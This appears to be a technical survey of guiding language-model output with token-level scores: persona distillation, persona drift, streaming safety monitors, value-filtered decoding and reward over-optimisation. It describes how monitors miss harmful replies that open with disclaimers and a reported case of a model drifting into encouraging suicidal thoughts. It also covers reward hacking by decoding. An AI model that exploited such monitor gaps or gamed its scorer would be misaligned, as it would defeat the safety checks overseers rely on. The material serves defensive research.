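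If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the first update makes tokens whose with-and-without score is high more likely and the others less likely. The student gets a target at every token, and the targets cover the kind of text it writes, including its mistakes.

Ye and colleagues distilled a system prompt for medical questions into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 500 test questions, the original model's accuracy was 68.4% without the prompt and 72.2% with it. After distillation, the model reached 76.7% without the prompt, compared with 75.2% when it was distilled on responses written by the teacher. These questions had right answers, so the results were easier to evaluate than a persona would be. *OPSRD* (2026), which distils a role prompt in a similar way, suggests that the role's effect on next-token preferences can provide useful guidance even when the role gives complete answers no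 clear advantage.

Xu and colleagues' OSPD applies this to characters. The teacher gets the full profile, and the student gets a shorter version. By the second stage of training, the shorter version contains only the character's identity and personality, so the student has to learn to reproduce the missing style, knowledge and history. It trains in conversations of 20 turns at first and 40 later, so it also learns to continue after its own lapses.

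The teacher model was confident about the next token at 38% of positions, often in catchphrases and facts, and uncertain at 42%, often in greetings and filler. Training pushed the student model to match the teacher's preferred tokens closely where the teacher was confident, and to keep a wider range of options where it was uncertain.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on characters from 771 books, then measured prompt-to-line consistency out of 100:

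| Training method | After 10 turns | After 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example dialogues | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning over many turns | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 |

OSPD scored 3.51 on CharacterBench, a role-playing benchmark with a scale of 1 to 5, but 3.29 when it was trained on conversations the student hadn't written. No other component that Xu and colleagues removed made as big a difference. They ran each main comparison only once, so the smaller differences could be noise. The measure used for the table also rates each line separately, so a supposedly gloomy cook could still score well after making 19 jokes, if each was acceptable on its own.

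### Rewarding replies instead of tokens

Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a conversation partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient seeking mental health support. A judge model checked each complete reply against the persona, and PPO used the result as the reward. Each decision was based on the whole conversation so far.

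Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. It also stayed high in longer conversations. Some improvement was expected because training and testing used the same measure. However, people's ratings of ten conversations also supported the result.

Human raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of consistency judgements, which makes it hard to define a better reward. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a persona as fixed. A patient who improves after 40 turns of good counselling may be more realistic than one who never changes, but the reward could penalise the improvement.

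*Open Character Training* (2025) also works with complete responses. It trained 11 written personas into small models, first on preference pairs, then on text in which the model reflects on its own character.

### Persona directions inside the model

A persona also affects a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The averages varied most along a direction running from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The models' default assistant was near the consultant end.

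Software can measure a model's position along this direction at every token. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept models close to the default assistant. Conversations about the model's own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users often moved models away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

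Lu and colleagues prevented this with activation capping, which keeps the activations within a normal range along the direction. It reduced harmful and bizarre responses without making the models less capable. The position along the direction describes the current persona. Unlike a value estimate, it doesn't forecast how the conversation will end, but it can trigger a correction before the persona drifts further.

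Capping along this direction keeps a model in its default assistant persona, which is the wrong one if the model is meant to play a ship's cook. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a related method that finds a direction for a trait from a written description of it. A developer could use a persona vector to make the cook gloomier, but that wouldn't stop him from misstating his age.

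## Can a refusal policy be applied to an unfinished response?

Software can apply a refusal policy while a response is being written, and on standard tests it misses or wrongly stops only a few percent of responses. However, those tests contain few replies whose opening gives the wrong impression of the whole. For example, a reply to a dangerous request can open with an apology and a sentence about the law, then give the user everything they asked for. A monitor that judged replies by their first sentences would let this one through. It would also stop a reply to a worried parent that quotes a cruel message in full before explaining how to report it.

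Researchers have found that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's responses, so whether a response starts by refusing or complying is weak evidence about the rest of it.

### Detecting a violation or forecasting one

The part of a refusal policy that forbids harmful content works much like a word ban. Once a response contains dangerous instructions, no later sentence can undo the violation. A monitor can therefore check the text so far for violations, but the user may have read the harmful content by the time the monitor detects it. The monitor could instead forecast the probability that the finished response will be harmful. If a safe response has a reward of 1 and a harmful one has a reward of 0, this probability is 1 minus the value of the prefix.

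*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two approaches would differ. A response begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities. The next sentence starts with "However" and introduces a step-by-step guide for people determined to poach anyway. At "However", there is nothing harmful yet for a detector to find, but a forecaster might already predict harmful content. That prediction could be wrong, since the sentence might have gone on to say that some communities depend on hunting for food.

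A classifier trained only on complete responses is a poor substitute for either kind of monitor. Li and colleagues trained one from Qwen2.5-7B and ran it on responses as they grew. It flagged 98% of the harmful responses but also 37% of the harmless ones. A monitor for unfinished text needs to be trained on labels for such text, which are hard to get because people often disagree about which token made a response harmful.

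### Where the token labels come from

Li and colleagues label individual words to train their Streaming Content Monitor. A language model first marks each sentence of a harmful response as harmful or harmless. Software then labels the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful, and all other words as harmless. This method is crude, since a word like "kitchen" is labelled harmful whenever it appears in a harmful sentence. Li and colleagues chose it after two more direct ways of finding harmful words gave unreasonable results. The monitor also learns to judge the complete response, and training penalises it for calling a response harmful without flagging any word in it.

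Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a monitor that learns where a response first becomes harmful. To find that point, several language models complete each prefix, and a classifier checks the results. If at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial, a large model judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The first token whose prefix fails both tests is labeled unsafe, as is every later token. The second test is needed because language models sometimes continue harmless text in harmful ways. It also makes the monitor a detector of harm already in the text, even though its labels come partly from completions.

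*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) introduced StreamGuard, a forecaster. Its labels come from 16 completions of each prefix, four from each of four models. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses scores each completion for harm, and the average score becomes the prefix's label.

The simplest approach gives every prefix the label of the finished response, as FUDGE does. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained Anthropic's output monitor this way. Kavumba and colleagues object that this approach marks openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful response, but such labels average out over many examples, as FUDGE's do. Rollouts make each label less noisy, but each label then requires generating 16 endings.

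Here are the labels that each method might give to three words of the poaching response. Suppose that 4 of the 16 completions are harmful after the first word, 14 after "However" and all 16 once the guide has begun:

| Source of labels | "Poaching" | "However" | A verb in the guide's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished response (Constitutional Classifiers) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Words in harmful sentences (Streaming Content Monitor) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
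| Completions and a judge (Qwen3Guard) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over completions (StreamGuard) | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1 |

At "However", 88% of the completions are harmful, which is enough for Qwen3Guard's first test, but the label is 0 because the judge does not flag the text so far.

### How early monitors stop a response

A monitor that stops at the first suspicious token will often stop harmless responses. The Streaming Content Monitor therefore waits until it has flagged *k* tokens, which need not be consecutive. As Li and colleagues raised *k* from 1 to 10, the share of stopped responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%. The share of harmful responses that the monitor stopped fell from about 99% to 91%.

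These figures come from a dataset in which 44% of responses are harmful. They imply that the monitor wrongly stopped about 15% of harmless responses at the lowest setting and about 1.5% at the highest. If only 1% of a service's responses were harmful, the highest setting would still produce about three false alarms for every two correct stops.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Since the harmful responses in the dataset average about 416 words, a typical stop would come after roughly 75 words. That is much better than waiting for the full response, but a user could have read a good deal by then.

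One version of Qwen3Guard flags a response when two tokens in a row look unsafe. The Qwen Team tested its timing on 813 harmful responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. When the text also included a model's informal reasoning before its answer, Qwen3Guard caught the problem within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. This version's average accuracy score was about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete responses.

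Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. To measure false alarms, they used harmless responses that share vocabulary with dangerous requests, much like the reply that quotes a cruel message. The last two rows are versions of StreamGuard that learned from only the most or least harmful of the completions instead of the average:

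| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, most harmful completion | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, least harmful completion | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful responses than Qwen3Guard without raising more false alarms. A smaller version with 3 billion parameters also missed fewer, but its false-alarm rate was 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for a Qwen3Guard model with 4 billion. The last two rows show that a developer can get earlier warnings by accepting more false alarms.

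This comparison is weaker evidence for forecasting than it looks. The two monitors started from different language models and were trained on different data, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The on-time figure also doesn't distinguish a warning that comes before the harmful sentence from one that comes at its last word. In 91% of the test responses, the harmful sentence is the first one, so the test contains few replies like the poaching example, where forecasting would help most.

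Anthropic's monitor predicts at every token whether the full response will be harmful, and it can stop the output as soon as the prediction passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues use the highest score so far as the prediction by the later part of training, because a stop can't be undone. Even a short delay in stopping can matter a great deal. During testing, a software bug let through up to 128 tokens after the monitor raised a flag, which made it look as if one tester had completely defeated the safeguards.

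### Changing course instead of stopping

Stopping a response leaves the user with a fragment, so some systems go back and try again. The Qwen Team added its monitor to CARE, a method that holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user. When the monitor flags a problem, CARE deletes the held text and steers the model toward a safer continuation, trying up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful requests, this raised Qwen3-4B's share of safe responses from 47.5% to 85.7%. The user waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

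Token-level guidance can avoid the rewriting by acting before each token is added to the response. But ordinary guidance adjusts the probabilities at every step, even in responses that would have been safe anyway, and these unnecessary changes may make a good answer less helpful or less fluent. A developer who could wait for complete responses could avoid this by discarding only the unsafe ones.

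Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, designed a method that limits how often this happens. The base model draws a token as usual, and a scorer estimates the value of the prefix with that token attached, which here is the chance that the finished response will be safe. If the value is at least a threshold *c*, the software keeps the token. Otherwise, it draws again. The resulting probabilities are:

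filtered probability = base probability ÷ *Z* if the value is at least *c*, and 0 otherwise

*Z* is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. This way of choosing the next token has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any that never goes below the threshold. If every token the base model draws passes, the filter does not change the response.

### The safety floor

Einbinder and colleagues prove that when the values are exact, a filtered response is at least as likely to end safely, from any prefix it reaches, as one that the base model finishes alone. Under the same conditions, they also prove that the filtered response's chance of ending safely is never below *c*.

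With exact values, the filter does much better than the floor suggests. A finished response that is unsafe has a value of 0, so the filter would block the token that completes it. Because value is a martingale, at least one next token always has a value as high as the prefix's, so the filter always has a token it can allow. Any threshold above zero would therefore prevent every unsafe response, provided that the prompt's value is above the threshold.

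A higher threshold can block valid responses, as happens in the toy model that should write exactly one B. At *c* = 0.2, the filter blocks only dead ends, so it behaves like a mask. At *c* = 0.3, it also blocks an opening B, which has a 1/4 chance of success. The model then writes ABA half the time and AAB the other half, but never BAA, which also meets the instruction. With perfect scores, there would be no reason to set the threshold that high. But a real scorer may fail to recognise harmful text even when the text is complete, so it helps to steer away from such text earlier.

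### How often the filter changes a safe response

Some responses look risky for a moment and still end safely, such as the one that quotes a cruel message. The filter interferes with such a response if its value ever drops below *c*. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. If *p* is the chance that the base model answers a given prompt safely, then:

share of safe responses changed ≤ *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) × average of (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

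The average is over the prompts that produced the safe responses. Suppose every prompt has a 90% chance of a safe answer and *c* is 0.2. The first factor is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 and the second is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Their product is about 0.028, so the filter changes at most about 2.8% of safe responses.

Counting responses shows why. Out of 1,000 responses from the base model, 900 end safely and 100 don't. When a response's value first drops below 0.2, its chance of ending safely is below 20%, so fewer than 20% of the responses that ever reach this point end safely. That is less than one safe response for every four unsafe ones. Since only 100 responses are unsafe, the group contains fewer than 25 safe ones, which is less than 2.8% of the 900.

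The formal proof uses the martingale property of value. It divides each prefix's probability among unsafe responses by its probability among safe ones. This ratio starts at 1, and its average across safe responses stays at 1 as the text grows. Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity of this kind has at most a 1 in *L* chance of ever reaching *L*. In the example, a value of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 36, so at most 1 in 36 safe responses, or 2.8%, ever fall to that value.

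The limit rises quickly with the threshold, from 11% at *c* = 0.5 to 44% at *c* = 0.8. It also rises when the base model is less safe. If only half of its answers were safe, the limit at *c* = 0.2 would be 25%. The true rate can be much lower than the limit. For the toy model at *c* = 0.3, the limit is 71%, but the filter changes a third of the successful strings, namely every BAA.

### Setting the threshold when the scores are estimates

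The proof requires exact values, but real scores are estimates. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to predict safety from the base model's internal state. For each of 5,000 prompts, they sampled 16 or 24 responses, and another language model judged whether each response was safe. They derived the training target for every token from the verdict on the complete response.

The scorer ranked responses well. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it gave a random unsafe response a worse score than a random safe one about 95% of the time, even when it used only the first quarter of each response. It did only slightly better on the last quarter (96%). Part of this success probably comes from recognising risky prompts, since the test compared responses to different prompts. The scores were less accurate as probabilities, with errors of 13 to 20 percentage points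 on average across three datasets, enough to make the formula's limit unreliable.

The solution is to choose the threshold by experiment, using a technique called conformal risk control:

1. Collect responses that the base model wrote without the filter and that the judge found safe.
2. Record the lowest score that each response received at any token.
3. Choose the highest threshold that leaves no more than a target share of these lowest scores below it, with a small correction for the size of the sample.

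For HH-RLHF, about 860 safe responses were available. With a target of 5%, the threshold must be low enough that at most 42 of these responses have a lowest score below it. On average, the filter will then change no more than 5% of new safe responses.

This guarantee holds however bad the scorer is. A poor scorer gives many safe responses a low score at some point, which forces the threshold down and makes the filter less useful. But the guarantee requires new prompts to resemble those in the sample. If users start asking different kinds of questions, or deliberately look for weaknesses, it may no longer hold.

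### Safer responses and their cost

The table shows results on HH-RLHF for different targets. The software drew up to 40 candidates for each token and used the highest-scoring one if none passed:

| Target limit on safe responses changed | Harmless responses | Helpful responses | All responses left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | – | 100% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% |
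| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% |

The filter can raise the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, but only if the developer allows it to change up to 45% of the responses that were already safe. When that limit was 5%, the filter made no measurable difference. The harmlessness figures have a standard error of about two percentage points.

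At the 5% setting, the filter changed 17% of all responses. Safe responses can account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so the filter must have changed most of the unsafe responses without making them safe. One likely reason is that a replacement token only has to score slightly above a low threshold, so the response can continue in much the same direction.

Einbinder and colleagues give examples of both outcomes. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model's reply opened with a disclaimer that it didn't endorse illegal activities and then gave advice on planning. The filtered reply was the same until the word "advice", where it had "tips" instead, and it then discussed how to appraise and collect jewellery. In another case, the base model declined to describe a homemade weapon and suggested reading about its history. The filtered reply included a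 disclaimer that its information was for educational purposes only and began to describe the weapon.

The drop in helpfulness is partly intended. The judge counted a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the request was harmful, and counted refusals as unhelpful. The figures therefore don't show how much the filter reduces helpfulness for people with legitimate questions.

The safety figures also depend heavily on the judge. The same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supplied the verdicts for training the scorer and testing the filter, so some of the improvement may come from the scorer learning that model's biases. Its verdicts matched the researchers' on 91% of a sample of 280 responses. One of its instructions was to mark any response that contained a slur as unsafe, even if the response quoted the slur to condemn it. A filter trained on these verdicts would learn to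 avoid such quotations, which would raise its safety score on the test.

The filter kept responses much closer to the base model's than other methods of steering by the same scores did. Those methods changed every response. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a second set of safety prompts, the filter did not balance safety and helpfulness better than the other methods, though its responses were still the most similar to the base model's. The filter was fairly fast, slowing from about 69 tokens per second at the 5% setting to 62 at 45%.

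### Adding noise to the scores

A scoring error affects the filter only if it moves a token's score across the threshold *c*. Errors of up to 0.1 change nothing if every candidate's true value is more than 0.1 from *c*, but they could change the choice completely if the allowed candidates all lie just above it. Guidance by expected reward uses the size of every score, so any error can shift its probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues prove that errors of up to η shift these probabilities by a total variation distance of at most tanh(λη ÷ 2). For errors of up to 0.1, this bound is 0.46 at λ = 10 and 0.01 at λ = 0.2.

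To test this, they added random noise to the scores at every token and compared the filter with Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues. The table shows the share of harmless responses without added noise and with the most noise they tried, which was twice as large as the scores' usual variation within a response:

| Prompts | Base model | Filter | Filter with noise | Controlled Decoding | Controlled Decoding with noise |
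|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

Across five noise levels and three datasets, the filter had the higher share in 14 of 15 comparisons. But the noise did little harm to Controlled Decoding either, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it harmed the filter more. Einbinder and colleagues ran Controlled Decoding at λ = 0.2, where even the largest possible gap between two scores changes the odds between two tokens by only 22%, so bad scores could do little harm. By contrast, they ran the filter at fairly aggressive settings, with targets of 45%, 85% and 65% for the three datasets.

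The table also omits how many safe responses the filter rewrites, a number the filter was designed to keep low. Noise can push a safe response's score below the threshold at any token, and this becomes likely over hundreds of tokens. The filter could then rewrite many more safe responses while the share of harmless responses stayed high.

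## When do scores on early tokens mislead decoding?

Scores on early tokens mislead decoding when they favour the wrong candidates, and stronger guidance usually makes this worse. An ordinary reward model may do this because its scores for unfinished text can be arbitrary. A scorer trained on prefixes can also fail, for example by predicting how a different writer would finish the response, or by overrating an unusual kind of text that guidance then makes common.

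### The score assumes the wrong writer

Suppose two tokens, A and B, are equally likely. If the base model writes the rest, the response succeeds 30% of the time after A and 50% after B. If guidance continues to the end, it succeeds 95% of the time after A and 60% after B. A score that assumes the base model will write the rest therefore favours B, although A is the better choice when guidance continues.

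This could happen if the scorer can detect the mistakes that tend to follow A but not those that follow B. A might open a long list, which guidance can cut short before it breaks a length limit. B might lead to a wrong statement about the refund policy, which the scorer can't detect. Weighting the tokens by the base model's chances would pick A 37.5% of the time, and 73% of responses would succeed.

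If the later guidance were exact, every response would succeed after either token, so there would be no mismatch to correct. B's higher score would be correct because B needs less steering. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the right score for ideal guidance includes a penalty for future KL divergence. At λ = 10, that score is 0.88 for A and 0.93 for B. A is better in practice only because real guidance prevents some failures and not others.

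Scoring early tokens by the base model's chances of success also works well when the early choice settles the outcome, whichever model writes the rest. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a model must find the branch of a star-shaped graph that leads to a given end point. Their base model had learned to pick a branch at random and then follow it correctly. Guidance by expected reward corrected the first step and brought accuracy close to 100%, about as high as their own method, Q♯. REINFORCE and RPO, which train the model itself, did no better than picking at random.

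One fix is to retrain the scorer on guided text. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* does this through Iterative Value Refinement, which uses the current scorer to guide the responses for the next round of training. In the example, training on guided responses would move A's score toward 0.95 and B's toward 0.60. But retraining also changes the guidance, so the scores always reflect responses guided by the previous round's scorer.

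Retraining the scorer can also undo guidance that already works. With exact guidance, the toy model always writes exactly one B, so a scorer trained only on those responses would have no examples of failure. It could learn to give every prefix a score of 1, which would leave the next round with no guidance. The training data therefore need some responses written with weaker guidance or none.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by having the guided model write up to a random point and the base model finish. This trains the scorer on the prefixes that guidance produces, while its prediction target stays the same in every round. The method helps with unfamiliar prefixes, but the scores would still favour B because they are based on the assumption that later guidance will be exact.

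A scorer borrowed from another project may have been trained to predict how well a different model would finish the response. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested a process reward model, which scores a solution after each step, on maths solutions from six language models. This scorer has no information about which model will finish the solution. On MATH-500, the average gap between its predicted success rate and the actual rate was 10 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 28 points for the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B.

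### Small errors at high guidance strength

Suppose two equally likely tokens each have a true value of 0.5, but the scorer gives the first 0.6 and the second 0.4. Guidance that adds λ times the score to each token's log-probability multiplies the odds of picking the first over the second by exp(λ × 0.2). At λ = 1, the model picks the overrated token slightly more often, with odds of 1.2 to 1. At λ = 10, the odds are 7.4 to 1, so it picks that token 88% of the time.

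Random errors also push the text away from the base model without improving it. If many equally good tokens share the probability, and the scoring errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

KL divergence per token ≈ λ² × σ² ÷ 2

With σ = 0.1, the distortion from noise is 0.005 per token at λ = 1 and 0.5 per token at λ = 10. Over a 100-token response, it adds up to 0.5 and 50, respectively. Doubling λ quadruples the distortion.

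Logarithmic scores are most sensitive to estimation errors when success is rare. Even at λ = 1, estimating a 1% chance of success as 5% makes a token five times as likely as it should be. The same four-point error on a 50% chance makes it only 1.08 times as likely.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a similar problem with log-ratios from DPO, which compare a token's probability before and after preference training. If training raises a token from 40% to 60%, its log-ratio is 0.41. If training raises a token from 0.0001% to 0.001%, its log-ratio is 2.3, although a change that small may be an accident of training. Picking the token with the highest log-ratio at every step typically produces degenerate text.

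*Alignment-Aware Decoding* addresses this problem by considering only tokens that are plausible under the preference-trained model. FUDGE's shortlist of 200 tokens helps in a similar way. The scorer can still misrank the plausible tokens, so the guidance strength has to suit its accuracy. Filtering by a threshold may also help, but its noise test was inconclusive. Errors can also accumulate over many tokens, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies backtracking as a remedy.

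### Cuts in the middle of a word

A reward model trained on complete responses may react to the form of a prefix as well as its content. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) noticed this problem in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* when guiding models that describe images. An incomplete word can lower the score of the most accurate candidate description.

In one example from Mañas and colleagues, the unguided model called an otter a brown bear. Suppose the software compared two unfinished descriptions, "a brown bear" and "a black ott". The second is heading towards the right answer but could score lower because "ott" isn't a word. The researchers avoid such comparisons by scoring candidates only at the ends of sentences. Their experiments compare scoring after every sentence with scoring less often, so they don't measure how much harm scoring mid-word would do.

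Even when every candidate ends with a complete word, one may finish a sentence while another opens a bracket. A reward model trained only on finished text might score the first higher just because its sentence is complete, and repeatedly using such scores to guide decoding could make the sentences too short.

If the software has to score every token, the scorer's training data should include prefixes cut after every token, as FUDGE's does. The data then contains half-written words from both successful and unsuccessful texts, so the scorer is less likely to penalise them. The software can instead let the base model finish the current word or sentence before scoring each candidate, but this adds a short rollout for every candidate.

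### Scores for several instructions at once

The chance that a response meets two instructions equals the product of their separate chances only if meeting one is independent of meeting the other. If each chance is 50%, the product is 25%, but the true chance of meeting both could be anything from 0% to 50%.

An error by the same factor for every candidate would do no harm, because it would cancel when the software rescales the probabilities. Problems arise when the instructions conflict more after one token than after another. Suppose a reply must have fewer than 100 words and state all five conditions of a refund policy, and the model can open in one of two ways:

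| Opening | Under 100 words | All five conditions | Product | True chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Short list | 40% | 40% | 16% | 40% |

After the first opening, half of the endings state every condition but run too long, and the other half are short enough but leave out a condition. After the second, 40% of the endings meet both instructions, and the rest go off topic and meet neither. Multiplying the success rates for the two instructions gives the first opening a higher score (0.25 versus 0.16), even though none of its endings meet both.

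The sums of the two chances, 1.0 and 0.8, correctly give the average number of instructions that the reply will meet, but they don't help because a reply that meets only one of the two instructions still fails.

The direct fix is to train one scorer to predict whether the response will meet all the instructions. This is difficult when few responses meet all of them, as was the case for Yang and Klein's couplets.

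A second repair adds the instructions one at a time. First guide the base model to meet instruction *a*, then treat the guided model as a new base model and train a scorer for instruction *b* on its responses. If the first scorer is exact, the second learns the chance of meeting *b* among responses that meet *a*. Multiplying this by the chance of meeting *a* gives the correct joint chance:

P(*a* and *b* | prefix) = P(*a* | prefix) × P(*b* | prefix, *a*)

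Each added instruction requires another round of sampling and training, and later scorers inherit the errors of earlier ones.

Graded rewards need weights as well, and good weights for one set of prompts may not suit another. Mañas and colleagues used one reward model that penalised descriptions for mentioning objects not in the image, and another that rewarded them for covering more of the objects that were. A weight of 1 uses only the first. They tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two collections of images:

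| Weight on avoiding false objects | COCO: false objects | COCO: objects covered | AMBER: false objects | AMBER: objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.1% | 81.3% | 7.6% | 49.3% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% | 3.4% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 4.4% | 60.8% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 6.5% | 63.8% |
| 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% | 14.8% | 64.3% |

The weight that best reduced false objects without losing coverage was about 0.25 on COCO and 1 on AMBER. COCO images had about twice as many detected objects as AMBER images, so their descriptions got lower coverage scores. Developers should therefore choose the weights using prompts like those the system will receive.

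### Text that the scorer overrates

A scorer can be accurate for almost all of the base model's responses and still be a poor guide, because decoding favours the responses with the highest scores. Suppose that scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 95% of responses, the true reward equals the score, but the 5% with the highest scores are worthless. Best-of-K then gives these averages:

| Number of samples (K) | Average score of the chosen response | Average true reward |
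|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The true reward peaks at four samples, although the score keeps rising as more are drawn. At 50 samples, the chosen response is nearly always one of the worthless ones. The same happens if guidance uses this score as its reward and is otherwise exact. The true reward then falls from 0.59 at λ = 5 to 0.52 at λ = 10 and 0.08 at λ = 50. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

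Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-K and several related methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So an imperfect scorer doesn't always lead to over-optimisation. But if the true reward has risen and then begun to fall, stronger selection won't bring it back up.

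This makes the best guidance strength fairly easy to find. HedgeTune, a tuning method, uses a sample of responses that have both the usual scores and more trustworthy ones, perhaps from a larger model, to calculate the strength at which the true reward peaks. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the usual scores were wrong only for the top 5%. Choosing the right strength still raised the true reward by about 10% over best-of-K, starting at around 50 samples. If a scorer always disagrees with the trusted reward, the best strength is zero.

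Over-optimisation also happens with reward models that nobody has altered. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with a general-purpose reward model. They then tried to prevent the problem by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. The penalty comes from a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers, so a large prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar. The table shows accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512:

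| Problems | Reward model: best, 512 | Reward minus penalty: best, 512 | Penalty alone: best, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, whose training problems supplied the typical answers. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The experiment shows that a familiarity check can be useful, but it may have succeeded partly because this reward model judged reasoning problems poorly.

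Machine translation has the same problem. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples many translations and picks the one that agrees best with the others according to a chosen quality metric. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026), using COMET as that metric raised COMET scores by 8.0 points but lowered BLEU by 0.5. BLEU measures only word overlap, so the translations may not have been worse. But the gain in COMET probably overstates any improvement, so a developer should evaluate guided text with a different scorer from the one that guided it.

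These results are for complete responses, whereas guidance relies on prefix scores many times in each response. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a search that writes several candidates for each step of a maths solution and keeps the ones with the highest prefix scores. They compared it with independent sampling by how often at least one finished solution was correct. The table shows the search's lead in percentage points with a scorer that predicts final success:

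| MATH problems | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where a good scorer would be most useful. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the search at some step dropped a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, because the scorer ranked it too low. These figures probably overstate the scorer's mistakes on MATH, because a partial solution counted as promising if even one of 16 rollouts from it was correct. Keeping some partial solutions regardless of their scores would make such losses less likely.

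### Testing a scorer before using it

A developer can find many of these problems by comparing prefix scores with rollouts. A scorer is well calibrated if about 70% of rollouts succeed from prefixes it scores at 0.7. The test should group prefixes by position, for example after 10%, 50% and 90% of the response, because accurate scores near the end can hide inaccurate ones near the beginning. With 100 prefixes per group and 32 rollouts per prefix, rollout noise adds a standard error of less than one percentage point to the group's average success rate.

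The prefixes should include some from the guided model, because guidance selects prefixes with high scores, and high scores are more likely to be overestimates. A scorer can therefore be well calibrated on the base model's prefixes but overconfident on the guided model's.

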